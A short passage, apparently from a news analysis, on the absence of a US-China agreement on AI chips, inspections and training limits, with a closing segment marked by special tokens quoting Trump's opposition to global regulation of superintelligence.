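The two countries are not known to have agreed to count chips, open data centres to inspection or limit training runs. The incident channel could still help a later agreement, because a government that received a worrying report could ask for an explanation before restarting its own programme. Exchanging test methods might also help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

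American policy is far from supporting a pause. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
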